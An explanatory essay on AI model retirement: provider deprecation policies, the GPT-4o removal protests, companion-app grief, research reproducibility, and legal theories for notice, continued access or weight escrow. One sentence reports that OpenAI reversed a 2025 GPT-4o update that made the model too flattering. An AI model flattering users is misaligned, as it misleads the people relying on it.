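# Should Law Regulate How AI Providers Retire Models That Users Depend On?

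## What happens when an AI provider retires a model?

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. The companies that sell access to the leading models usually don't hand over the weights. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) keep them on their own computers or those of cloud partners, and customers send requests there over the internet, either by typing into a chat app or through an API, an interface that lets other software use the model.

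AI providers regularly withdraw models, often within a year or two of release, and replace them with newer ones. By then some customers have built products or research around the old model, and some people have grown attached to it. The question is whether the law should limit how providers retire models, by requiring notice, continued access, or a deposit of the weights with a third party.

Customers cannot keep using a retired model, because every request to it fails from the shutdown date on, as Kim (2026) points out in *When the Model Retires*, a study of how open-source projects cope with retirements. They still have their instructions, saved conversations and surrounding code, but they never had a copy of the model. By contrast, someone who owns a word processor from the 1990s can use it for as long as a computer will run it, whatever its maker does. Programmers can likewise keep using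 one version of a library, a package of ready-made code that a program includes.

### From deprecation to retirement

Software specifies a model by name in each request. Some names refer to a snapshot, a dated version that does not change while the provider offers it, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. Others are aliases, which the provider can point at a different version at any time, such as Google's `gemini-flash-latest`.

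Providers use slightly different terms, but the order of events is much the same. A model starts out as active. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's public list of retirement dates, has an extra "legacy" stage for models that receive no more updates and may be next to be withdrawn. The next stage is deprecation, when the provider announces that it will withdraw the model on a stated date. The provider recommends a replacement, and OpenAI and Anthropic also email customers who are using the model through their APIs. The announcement starts a notice period, during which the model works as before and customers are supposed to test the replacement and change their code. Google Cloud, Google's platform for businesses, stops admitting new users to a model one month before withdrawing it.

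Users lose access to a model on its retirement date, which OpenAI and Google call "shutdown". A request to a retired Claude model returns a 404 ("not found") error. OpenAI also shuts down fine-tuned models, which customers have trained further on their own data, on the same schedule as the models they are based on.

Google has recently begun redirecting requests for retired models to newer ones instead of letting them fail. On 8 October 2026 it announced that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now went automatically to its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash. On 1 December it announced the same change for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* from Releasebot, a service that copies vendors' announcements. Requests for 2.5 Pro are now charged at 3.8 Flash's prices, and some old settings no longer work. This is still retirement, since nobody can reach the old model.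 Redirecting requests can spare customers an outage, but it also removes the error message that would have told them something had changed.

### Four events that users experience alike

Users who say "they took my model away" may mean any of several things, and a legal rule written for one of them may not cover the others.

Retirement of a snapshot is the plainest. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, and requests that still name it fail.

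An alias is a model name that the provider can point to a different model. Google switched `gemini-flash-latest` to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. It emails customers two weeks before such a switch, but on 20 July 2026 Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, which tracks edits to Google's documentation, recorded a clarification that the two weeks' notice applies to breaking changes, meaning those that stop existing software from working. The notice seems not to cover a switch that only changes the answers. Users can also find it hard to tell whether a switch has happened. In a forum post titled *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?*, developers who had been scoring short audio clips with the same settings since April reported less consistent results and asked Google whether it had swapped the model. Output can vary for other reasons, so the post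 is not evidence of a swap, but it does show that paying customers could not find out on their own.

A provider can also remove a model from its chat app but keep it in the API. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o, a model with a devoted following, would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, with no change in the API "at this time". OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that old conversations continue on newer models. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026 but stays in the API until 1 April 2027, so programmers can use it for more than a year after people who only use the app lost access.

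The last case is the closure of a whole service. OpenAI shut its Assistants API, a toolkit for building chat assistants, on 26 August 2026 after a year's notice, and directed developers to a successor. It gave users of its Sora 2 video models and the Videos API six months' notice, ending on 24 September 2026. *Deprecations*, the August 2026 version of OpenAI's retirement list, recommends no replacement for these, so those customers had nothing at OpenAI to migrate to.

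### What the providers promise

All three companies publish terms for retirement. They wrote the terms themselves and can rewrite them.

| Provider | Published promise | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models; at least 3 months for specialised variants and image models; for previews, "much shorter notice, such as 2 weeks" | The API, not ChatGPT |
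| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models; active models also carry a "not sooner than" date | API platforms that Anthropic operates, not the Claude app |
| Google | An "earliest" or "not before" date for many generally available Gemini models; at least two weeks for previews, by Kim's summary | The Gemini API and Google Cloud, not the Gemini app |

"Generally available" means released for ordinary commercial use. A preview is an early release that the provider advises against building a business on.

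OpenAI's terms are the most generous for mainstream models, and it has usually kept to them. For example, GPT-5 and o3 received exactly six months' notice, from 11 June to 11 December 2026. But on 14 October 2026, OpenAI deprecated GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions with three months' notice, setting the shutdown for 14 January 2027. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), an article for website owners, noted the mismatch and found no reason for it in OpenAI's entry. The policy allows a faster timeline when "safety or compliance concerns" require one, but OpenAI has not said that they did in this case.

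OpenAI also changed the policy during the year. In August the three-month class covered only specialised variants, and the image models that OpenAI had deprecated in June were getting six months' notice. By November it had added image models to the three-month class and removed a sentence promising "as much notice as reasonably possible" in safety cases. On 10 November it gave users of one image model, GPT Image 2, three months' notice.

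Anthropic promises less notice, at least 60 days, and has met that minimum for every dated retirement on its list. In 2025 some customers got far more, with 181 days for those on Claude 2 and 189 for those on Claude Opus 3. Since December 2025, however, every dated notice has been 60 to 62 days, at or just above the minimum. The "not sooner than" dates give some earlier warning, and for recent models they fall one year after release.

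Google makes a different sort of promise, because an "earliest" retirement date sets a minimum life for the model but not how much warning customers will get. In May 2026, for example, Google Cloud listed Gemini 2.5 Pro's retirement as "not before October 16, 2026". In early August, Tech Dev Notes recorded that Google had removed the shutdown dates for the 2.5 models from the Gemini API documentation. On 18 September Google limited the models to existing users, but said that they were "not deprecated" and would stay "until further notice". On 2 November it deprecated 2.5 Pro, giving customers 29 days' firm notice before it began rerouting requests on 1 December.

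Some Google models got less notice. Google's log has no warning for Gemini 3.7 Flash before the day the rerouting was announced. Gemini 3 Pro Preview shut down on 9 March 2026, eleven days after the notice in the log, which is less than two weeks even for a preview. In the September 2025 version of *Gemini models*, Google also reserved the right to swap one "experimental" model for another without notice.

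These published minimums protect developers but don't cover the chat apps, whose users depend on whatever the company decides at the time. ChatGPT users had fifteen days' warning before GPT-4o was retired, although business, enterprise and education customers could still use it in their custom assistants until 3 April.

Even for developers, a model's retirement date can depend on where they bought access, because cloud companies that resell other firms' models may set their own timetables. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models, sets a retirement date 18 months after launch and reserves the right to make an emergency retirement if a model has security or compliance problems. Amazon also sets its own dates for Claude on its Bedrock service. One host may therefore stop serving a model while another still sells it.

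### Why providers retire models, and how fast

The reason providers give most plainly is limited capacity. Serving a model ties up scarce specialised chips, and Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says that cost and complexity grow roughly in line with the number of models on offer. When Google restricted its 2.5 models, it similarly said it wanted enough capacity for existing users and new applications.

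OpenAI tends to cite low demand and simplicity when it retires models. When it announced GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that retiring models lets it focus on the ones most people use. For a batch of API retirements in April 2026, it said it aimed to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model.

OpenAI and Anthropic both open their retirement pages by saying that they retire old models as "safer and more capable" ones arrive. Yet none of the API notices that OpenAI posted between January 2025 and July 2026 attributes a retirement to a safety defect in the model. Safety may still have influenced some of these decisions, but readers cannot tell from the public notices.

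The table shows the pace of retirement in five cases. Where a provider's list has no release date, the first date comes from the snapshot's name and can differ from the release date by some days.

| Model | Released | Deprecated | Retired | Time on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (second version) | 22 Oct 2024 | 13 Aug 2025 | 28 Oct 2025 | 12 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 Feb 2025 | 18 Feb 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 16 months |
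| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 14 Apr 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 16 Apr 2025 | 22 Apr 2026 | 23 Oct 2026 | 18 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 (rerouted) | 8 weeks |

Kim cites trackers that estimate model lifetimes have fallen from 18–24 months to 6–12 months. Four of these five models lasted at least a year, so the lower range looks too pessimistic for mainstream models up to mid-2026. But Google's latest releases suggest that lifetimes are getting shorter. Google released Gemini 4 Argon as its most capable model on 13 October 2026, deprecated it on 1 December and will reroute its users from 15 December, nine weeks after launch.

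Providers also retire models in batches. OpenAI set the same end date for o4-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, o1 and o3-mini, in what Kim calls the largest deprecation notice up to that time. A company that had spread its work over several OpenAI models as a precaution could have found that all of them expired on the same day.

### Three proposals

Three kinds of legal rule could change these terms.

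A mandatory notice period would set a legal minimum for the time between deprecation and retirement. Providers could still retire any model, but they would have to wait at least that long after deprecating it. For most of the API models described above, the law would make an existing voluntary promise binding. For chat apps, if the law covered them, the notice requirement would be new.

A continued-access obligation would go further by requiring that a model stay usable after its provider wants to withdraw it, whether the provider or someone else runs it. Something similar already exists commercially. OpenAI tells developers that they may in some cases be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. The obligation would make access a right, and lawmakers would have to decide who has that right, for how long and at what price.

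Under escrow, the provider would deposit the model's weights with a third party, who would release them only if an agreed event occurred, such as the provider's bankruptcy. Until then, users could not use the deposited weights. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but it keeps them itself, so no outsider could release them if the company changed its mind or went out of business.

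Any of the three could include a safety exception that lets the provider withdraw a model early because it is dangerous. OpenAI's notice policy already has one, and OpenAI alone decides when it applies. A statute would have to specify who makes that decision and whether anyone can challenge it.

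## What do people lose when a model they rely on is withdrawn?

Each of these rules would burden providers, so the case for it depends partly on how badly retirement hurts users and whether the rule would prevent that harm. Retirements have broken business software, upset people who had grown close to a chatbot, and stopped scientists from repeating their experiments. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, whose users protested both times OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT.

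### The GPT-4o case

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, a study of the protests, Wu (2026) calculates that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other model except the first. OpenAI kept updating it during that time, and in April 2025 reversed one update that had made it too flattering.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from most ChatGPT users. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, warned that losing the model without notice could shock people who relied on it for life advice. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI later said that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT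 next month* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement.

In September 2025 OpenAI limited when those subscribers got answers from GPT-4o. It announced on 2 September that it could send some sensitive conversations to a different kind of model, whichever model the user had chosen. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models mid-conversation if the topic was sensitive or emotional. Subscribers could still select GPT-4o, but people who confided in it might get their answer from another model.

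OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. In a press release, the #keep4o community accused the company of breaking its promise to give plenty of notice. The accusation seems fair, since users had fifteen days' warning. OpenAI has since given longer warnings. According to its *Model Release Notes*, on 28 May 2026 it gave ChatGPT users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3.

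GPT-4o stayed in the API after it left ChatGPT, but users soon lost access to the version they knew. In March 2025 OpenAI released the version then running in ChatGPT to developers as `chatgpt-4o-latest` and said it planned to bring the same improvements to a dated snapshot. By August 2026 it had not done so, according to Wu. OpenAI withdrew the alias on 17 February 2026, four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. The two remaining GPT-4o snapshots, which OpenAI's retirement list shows as available until January 2027, date from August and November 2024.

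### What the protesters said they had lost

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts that used the #keep4o hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025, when OpenAI first removed and then restored GPT-4o. About 13% of the posts described dependence on the model for work. These users had learned its quirks and built routines around its output, and one called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". About 27% expressed attachment, describing GPT-4o as a friend, a comfort or a partner, and 6% expressed both. Some users had named their chatbot and believed it could not exist on any other model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Nearly 60% of the posts fitted none of Lai's categories.

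Reactions to losing a model may differ between languages. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, over 90% of them from X. Attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones, which contained more jokes, insults and complaints about performance. Naito attributes the gap to culture, arguing that Japanese users are more inclined to see themselves through their relationships. But the sample is small and there is no information about who wrote the posts, so the gap could equally come from differences in who uses X in each language. It is still a reason not to generalise from English posts alone.

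Wu's study is much larger and covers the second removal too. Wu collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts in 38 languages, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and had an AI model, GPT-4o mini, sort them into categories. About 40% of the intelligible posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. These were the main reasons, with up to two counted per post:

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
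|---|---|
| Trust and an ongoing relationship | 37% |
| The model's manner or the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Practical help and a shared working history | 11% |

The 37% is a share of the posts that gave a reason, and it falls to about 15% when all intelligible posts are counted. Wu has also not finished checking the AI's sorting. So far, one person has independently re-sorted 200 posts, by reason only, and agreed moderately to substantially with the majority choice of five AI models.

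Attachment appears in 15% to 78% of posts, depending on the language, the search terms and the definition. All three researchers still found more talk of attachment than of work. That may partly reflect where they looked, since a firm whose software has stopped working is more likely to contact its supplier than to post under a protest hashtag.

Many protesters said the newer models were cold. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had an automated judge score replies to 14 emotionally difficult conversations. They found no significant difference in empathy between GPT-4o and two smaller successors, although the newer models were better at noticing a crisis. Neither successor was the full-size GPT-5, so the result does not show whether subscribers got an equal replacement. Users may also have missed a familiar manner, which an empathy score would not capture.

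### Companion apps that changed or closed

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, so users are meant to become attached to it. Researchers have studied Replika the most. In 2023 its maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play, and chatbots that had taken part in it began replying "let's change the subject". This was a change to a service rather than a retirement, since nobody lost access to Replika, but many users felt that the companion they knew had gone.

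*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), a Harvard Business School working paper, used the update as a natural experiment, comparing data from before and after a change the researchers did not control. It tested whether users would mourn and whether their mental health would suffer. Posts about mental health on Replika's Reddit forum rose fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total, according to the summary in *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026). Because these figures count posts, they can't be used to work out how many users became unwell.

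The same researchers surveyed users shortly after the update. According to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of the psychology of relationships with chatbots, users who felt more strongly that their companion's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health. The link could run in both directions, because people already in distress may be quicker to feel that their companion has changed.

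The Replika research is also one of the few sources on how long the distress lasts. Posts expressing fear, sadness, disgust or anger stayed above their earlier level for close to a month. The removal was temporary, however, and a permanent one might have caused distress for longer. People who left the forum in despair would also no longer have been counted.

Another companion app, Soulmate, closed altogether. Jaime Banks studied its users in 2024 and found, in Lai's summary, that they described the ending as a deletion, a departure or a death. Users who saw the companion as something portable tried to recreate it on another service, while those who saw it as part of the app grieved as if it had died. Lai places most GPT-4o protesters in the second group, which would explain why so few of them discussed moving elsewhere. In Wu's count, only 2% of intelligible posts were mainly about alternatives.

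Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, reviewed research on AI companions that changed or disappeared. Across the 14 studies that qualified, out of 977 records screened, users reported separation distress, depressive symptoms, isolation and grief. The reviewers say the evidence does not establish emotional dependence on a companion AI as a clinical disorder. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, a paper about mental health apps, likewise says distress after a sudden withdrawal may be an expected response. It also warns of a more extreme risk in rare cases, such as users with delusional attachments. The paper proposes a concept and does not estimate how many people are at risk.

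### How common is serious harm?

These studies show that some people suffered and describe the suffering in detail, but they cannot show how common serious harm was. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's accounts averaged almost ten posts each, so a fairly small number of committed people wrote much of the material. Neither study captured people who switched to GPT-5 without minding, or people who were too distressed or embarrassed to post. Lai also points out that people write posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief. None of the three #keep4o studies measured anyone's health before and after the removal.

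OpenAI's January 2026 figure, that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, is of limited use. The company did not say whether it meant all users or only paying ones, to whom it had restored the model. If it counted everyone, the share among people who could choose GPT-4o was higher. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users at the time, so even 0.1% could mean several hundred thousand people. The figure also does not separate users who were attached to the model from those who just preferred its prose.

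OpenAI is better placed than outside researchers to fill this gap because it knows which accounts used GPT-4o every day. It could survey a random sample of those users before a retirement and again some months later. The survey would reach users who haven't spoken publicly, and lawmakers could use it to estimate how often users are harmed rather than rely on testimonies.

### Experiments that nobody can repeat

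Scientists study AI models and also use them as research tools, for instance to sort thousands of documents. Other researchers normally check such work by running it again, which they cannot do once the provider has retired the model.

Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched the abstracts of biomedical papers from January 2022 to March 2026 for named language models and found 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. About 78% of the mentions were of commercial models that researchers access through a provider. In 42% of all mentions, the provider had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. Some papers came out after the model they used had been retired, partly because peer review is slow. This happened to a third of the papers that used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet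 3.5.

The 42% is probably too low by now. Wolfrath and colleagues collected their retirement dates in July 2026, before OpenAI had set one for GPT-4o, the second most used model in their sample with about 1,300 papers. OpenAI has since set a date, so every GPT-4o paper published in the two years before the shutdown now belongs in the at-risk group. Their own study has the same problem, because they used a GPT-4o snapshot that OpenAI is about to retire to read the abstracts, although they accessed it through Microsoft, whose dates may differ. Wu also used GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI is retiring at the same time, to sort the #keep4o posts.

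When a provider withdraws a model, researchers can no longer repeat studies that relied on it. The findings do not become false as a result, and readers can still inspect the data, code and recorded answers. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), in which researchers audited their own work, cites a case from 2024. After OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003, Johnson and Obradovich could no longer resubmit the prompts from their published study. The audit itself found that four of the eight model variants tested were gone within a month of the measurements.

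Being unable to repeat a study after its model is retired matters more when the model was a research tool than when it was the subject of the study. A study of how well a particular model reads X-rays loses much of its practical use at retirement anyway, because hospitals can no longer buy that model. But when researchers used the model to study something else, other people may cite their conclusions for years after it is retired. Anyone who doubts those conclusions can only repeat the work with a different model and guess at the reason for any difference in the results.

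Results can also change while a model is still on offer. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) reports that the accuracy of one model's predictions shifted sharply within a day, and traces the shift to a change in OpenAI's API on 20 November 2024. Keeping a model available under the same name would therefore not be enough for science, which needs fixed snapshots. About 12% of the mentions that Wolfrath and colleagues counted were of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and keep. The team recommends using these models for work that others must be able to repeat years later, and archiving a copy of the weights with the paper.

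### Users with adapted ways of working

A replacement that suits most people may not suit someone who has arranged their work around a disability. The evidence for this is anecdotal. In *Concern*, a post on OpenAI's forum about the retirement of ChatGPT's Standard Voice mode, one subscriber says that speaking "suits the way my brain works" and is faster than typing. The newer voice mode gave shallower answers and could not run the custom actions that linked ChatGPT to the subscriber's other software, so routines that relied on them stopped working. The post does not mention a diagnosis, and OpenAI was retiring a feature rather than a model, but the case shows how a retirement could take away one user's means of doing a task while others lose only an option they preferred.

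*OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models*, a news report in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, mentions accessibility worries among the #keep4o protesters. Wu does not separate these from other ethical concerns in his categories, so his data cannot show how many protesters had them.

### Would more time have reduced the losses?

The losses differ in severity and in how much a longer notice period could have reduced them. The grades below are judgements, and the evidence is most limited for the grave cases.

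| Loss | Severity | Would longer notice have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis in a vulnerable user | Potentially grave; frequency unknown | Perhaps, if the user found other support in time |
| Tools adapted to a disability | Possibly serious, if the user has no other way to do the task | Only if a replacement offers the same function |
| Grief over a companion | Real distress, which lasted weeks in the Replika case | A little |
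| Personal work routines | Mostly inconvenience; lost income for some | Yes, in most cases |
| Repeatable research | No direct injury, but a permanent loss | Hardly |

More time before a model is withdrawn helps most with work. OpenAI said some subscribers needed it in August 2025, and people who use a model for drafting or brainstorming can test a replacement while the old one still runs. Researchers could use a notice period to finish a study or run extra checks. But Wolfrath and colleagues found an average gap of about 18 months between a paper's publication and its model's retirement, and other scientists may want to repeat the work long after that.

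With a little warning, people attached to a chatbot may be able to save some of what they would otherwise lose when it closes. Doubao, a Chinese AI service, gave users eleven days' notice before it closed their user-built agents on 15 July 2026. *After the lights go out* (Ling and Zou, 2026) followed 114 accounts on the social network Weibo before and after the closure. In the days before it, about 20% of their posts on the subject discussed saving conversations or settings and 13% discussed moving the agent elsewhere, while fewer than 2% discussed using another service as a simple substitute. Some of these posts were reposted news, and they do not prove that anyone succeeded in saving or moving anything. Doubao also let users save their records for a further period after the closure, so a provider can prevent the loss of records without running the old model any longer.

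Notice can also give people a chance to say goodbye, which one GPT-4o user quoted by Lai regretted not having. Yet the warning in January 2026 did not calm the protest. Wu found that posting peaked around the removal in February, at a higher level than the peak in August 2025, when OpenAI had given no warning. The comparison is imperfect because by February the campaign had had six months to organise and the removal looked final.

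How a provider removes a model may affect users' anger more than their grief. In Lai's sample, 52% of posts that described the change as "forced" or something similar also mentioned users' rights, compared with about 15% of other posts. Expressions of grief were no more common in those posts than in the rest. Only 31 posts used such strong words, so this is weak evidence at most. If the pattern holds more widely, a fairer process would make users feel less wronged but leave most of their sadness.

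The protesters' demands suggest that notice alone would have satisfied few of them. Wu found that among posts that made a demand, 42% called for GPT-4o to be kept or restored, and 46% called for OpenAI to explain its decisions and answer for them. About 12% called for a fair transition, including reasonable notice and an adequate replacement, and fewer than 4% for long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently.

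## Do users have a claim to the model they rely on?

People can lose something they depended on without having a claim against anyone. When a local shop closes, its regular customers may be worse off, but the owner rarely owes them anything. Advocates for users of retired models therefore need a reason to treat AI providers differently. They have argued from reliance, market failure, relationships and property, and these arguments do not all support the same rule.

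### Reliance

According to the argument from reliance, a provider that encouraged people to depend on a model and profited when they did owes them some care when it retires the model. Providers can hardly say the dependence surprised them. In 2025 Anthropic described its models as "becoming closely integrated into our users' lives" and acknowledged that retirement has downsides even when the replacement is clearly better.

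Two existing legal doctrines come close to this argument. Under promissory estoppel, an American court can enforce a promise that was not part of a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. In England the doctrine generally works only as a defence. For example, General Liquors, an Indiana wholesaler, distributed Bacardi's products under an arrangement that either side could end at any time. By the summer of 1987 it had lost two other big suppliers, each on the thirty days' notice customary in the trade, and its president was considering selling the business. On 9 July Bacardi assured him that General would remain its distributor if sales held up and the market did not change. About two weeks later he turned down an offer for the business. Within days Bacardi gave its line to a competing distributor, and he had to sell to the same bidder on worse terms.

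In *D & G Stout, Inc. v. Bacardi Imports, Inc.* (1992), Judge Miller enforced the promise, even though it was conditional and Bacardi had not known about the sale talks. But he awarded the wholesaler less money than it wanted and did not require Bacardi to keep supplying it.

Individuals can also use the doctrine against online companies. Cecilia Barnes sued Yahoo for failing to remove profiles of her that a former boyfriend had posted, even though it had said it would remove them. *Barnes v. Yahoo opinion on remand* (2009), a note by the law firm Proskauer, reports that an Oregon court let her claim go ahead. She had to show that Yahoo made a promise, that it could foresee her relying on the promise, and that she did rely on it and substantially changed her position.

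GPT-4o's users can point to Sam Altman's promise of "plenty of notice". But when he first agreed to bring the model back, he said in a post that Willison copied that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to support it, so nobody could reasonably have thought he was promising to keep it forever. A subscriber suing over the fifteen days' notice in 2026 would have to show how they acted on the promise, such as by paying for a year in advance, and what they lost because the notice was short. Many users' main loss was distress, which courts seldom compensate in cases about broken promises. Developers have a firmer promise to rely on, because OpenAI's policy promised six months' notice for mainstream models and GPT-4o got three.

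Even a clear promise may be unenforceable if it conflicts with a written contract. In 2023 a federal appeals court applied Minnesota law to a dispute between a manufacturer and DeGidio, a sales representative it had dropped without cause. The court found neither an implied contract nor promissory estoppel (Loken, 2023). According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, the court held that an oral promise could not change the written termination terms, and that a contract with no time limit would have been terminable at will anyway.

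The other doctrine, reasonable notice, doesn't require a promise about how the arrangement will end. When a contract has no end date, courts often infer that either side may end it with reasonable notice. In *Staffordshire Area Health Authority v South Staffordshire Waterworks* (1978), a water company had agreed in 1929 to supply a hospital at a fixed price "at all times hereafter". By the 1970s inflation had made the price very low, and the company gave six months' notice. The English Court of Appeal allowed it to end the agreement, even though the contract seemed to promise that price forever. The hospital had relied on the arrangement for over forty years, but was entitled only to time to make other arrangements.

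This rule fits retirement fairly well, but it applies only where a contract leaves a gap, and a provider can close the gap by writing its own termination terms. Retiring a model also changes the service a ChatGPT subscriber gets without ending the subscription.

Lawmakers could borrow the principle without these limits. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) notes that no regulation requires notice in proportion to how long an AI agent has been in use, while strict rules govern the withdrawal of medical devices that patients depend on in comparable ways. Proportionate notice would give users of GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, more time than users of a model that lasted eight weeks.

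### Market failure

Another argument for intervention applies even if the provider promised nothing. Customers choosing a model can compare price and quality immediately, but they can only guess how long it will last and how much work it will take to leave, so offering a long life wins a provider few customers. Once customers have built around the model, leaving is expensive, and few will switch providers because the model is retired. By one count, only about 8% of customers change provider.

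Research on other online services supports parts of this account. Wu cites Chen and Hitt, who found that switching costs varied widely between online brokers. Wu also cites Engels, who argued that people who cannot take their data with them lose bargaining power when prices or services change.

OpenAI and its rivals give customers some warning by publishing retirement dates, but customers often have to choose a model before it has a date, and dates can change. *The Deprecation Date That Moved While It Sat in Your Backlog* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, complains that providers often email customers about the first announcement but not about later changes. It recommends a program that checks the provider's page every day, which is sensible for a software team but doesn't help someone who only uses the app.

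Defenders of the present system reply that business customers can bargain. Wu accepts that large organisations can often protect themselves through contracts and technical resources, but says that individuals and smaller organisations usually can't. This difference would be a reason to write a rule for customers on standard-form contracts and let large firms negotiate their own terms.

Competition might also protect users who depend on a model. OpenAI promises longer notice than Anthropic, so a customer who values stability has some choice. But if providers were competing hard on stability, their terms should be improving, and in 2026 OpenAI's terms for image models got worse. That may be because most customers prefer newer or cheaper models, in which case the market is giving them what they want. Customers rarely switch providers, but this could be because they are satisfied or because they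 are trapped.

Some evidence suggests that providers retire models people still want. Anima Labs, an organisation that has offered to help set up a foundation for preserving models, says the second version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 was more popular than many newer models when Anthropic deprecated it. Its figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. But Anthropic may have had a more profitable use for the same chips.

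Open-weight models give users the most complete protection against retirement, but Google Cloud also retires the open models it hosts, so customers have to run the model themselves or find another host. An open model helps only people who chose it at the start, and some users already attached to a closed model have tried to imitate it without the original weights. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes users who try to preserve a companion by writing instructions for its behaviour or moving it to another platform, and Fortune's *Panicked about losing GPT-4o* (2026) reports on users building do-it-yourself versions.

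The natural remedy for this kind of failure is information that customers can rely on when they buy. A provider could state a binding minimum life for each model and a notice period before retiring it. Customers who needed a model for longer could then pay for that, and providers would learn how much customers value stability. A general duty to keep models running is harder to justify, because every provider would have to supply, and every customer would indirectly pay for, continued access that informed buyers might not choose.

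### Relationship

Neither argument helps much when a user has lost an AI companion. In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, Lange (2026) bases a moral argument for such users on who controls the companion, not on whether the AI has feelings.

According to Lange, a friendship ordinarily meets three conditions. Each friend's words and actions are their own ("independence"). No outsider can dictate how either friend behaves ("non-control") or replace one of them while the friendship continues ("non-substitutability"). An AI companion meets none of these conditions. Its provider sets its personality, can rewrite it overnight, and can put a different model behind the same name and conversation history. The user cannot hold anyone in the conversation to account for the change, because the companion did not make it and the company is not taking part. Lange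 calls the provider's position "unilateral relationship revision power".

Lange argues that a provider does wrong when it holds this power while designing a product that leads people to expect the commitment of a personal relationship. The power is not wrong in itself, since novelists have it over their characters. He compares the provider to a financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust and then says that she never formally promised anything. The adviser still has obligations, and so does her firm if it scripted the whole approach. Lange also argues that even a provider that gives notice and pays compensation does some wrong if it keeps inviting expectations that it has arranged not to be bound by. This wrong is "pro tanto", meaning that it counts against the design but other considerations can outweigh it.

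Lange argues that companion apps are built to affect users even when they know they are talking to software, and that a disclaimer in the terms they accepted does not cancel an obligation created by the provider's conduct. This is convincing for an app whose chatbot tells a lonely person "I'll always be here for you", but less so for a general assistant like ChatGPT. For general assistants, Lange makes the weaker argument that providers who can foresee companion-like use and let it continue must either design the assistant to discourage that use or accept the obligations that come with it.

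But a provider that takes the first option may do what the #keep4o protesters were complaining about. Wu notes that OpenAI had presented a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. A company could therefore largely meet Lange's standard for future users by making its models less warm, and still owe something to people already attached to the warmer one.

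Lange says that a firm's obligations to its users do not require it to sustain the relationship "in perpetuity". He suggests independent review of updates, mandatory notice, help with moving when a service closes, and a way for users to take their conversation history elsewhere. He also suggests advance notice of personality changes, with a period in which users can opt out. The opt-out period requires a little more than notice, because the firm has to keep the old version running for anyone who opts out. Munn and Weijers, whom Lange cites, argued in 2022 that companies should safeguard the friendships their products make possible, particularly against unilateral termination, but they presented this as corporate social responsibility.

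Requiring providers to keep an old model available would not solve the problem Lange identifies, either, because the provider would still control the model's instructions, safety filters and memory. His criticism does not apply to companions that people run on their own machines, since no outsider can revise them. His reasoning is closer to an argument for releasing a model to its users than for requiring the company to host it, although he proposes neither.

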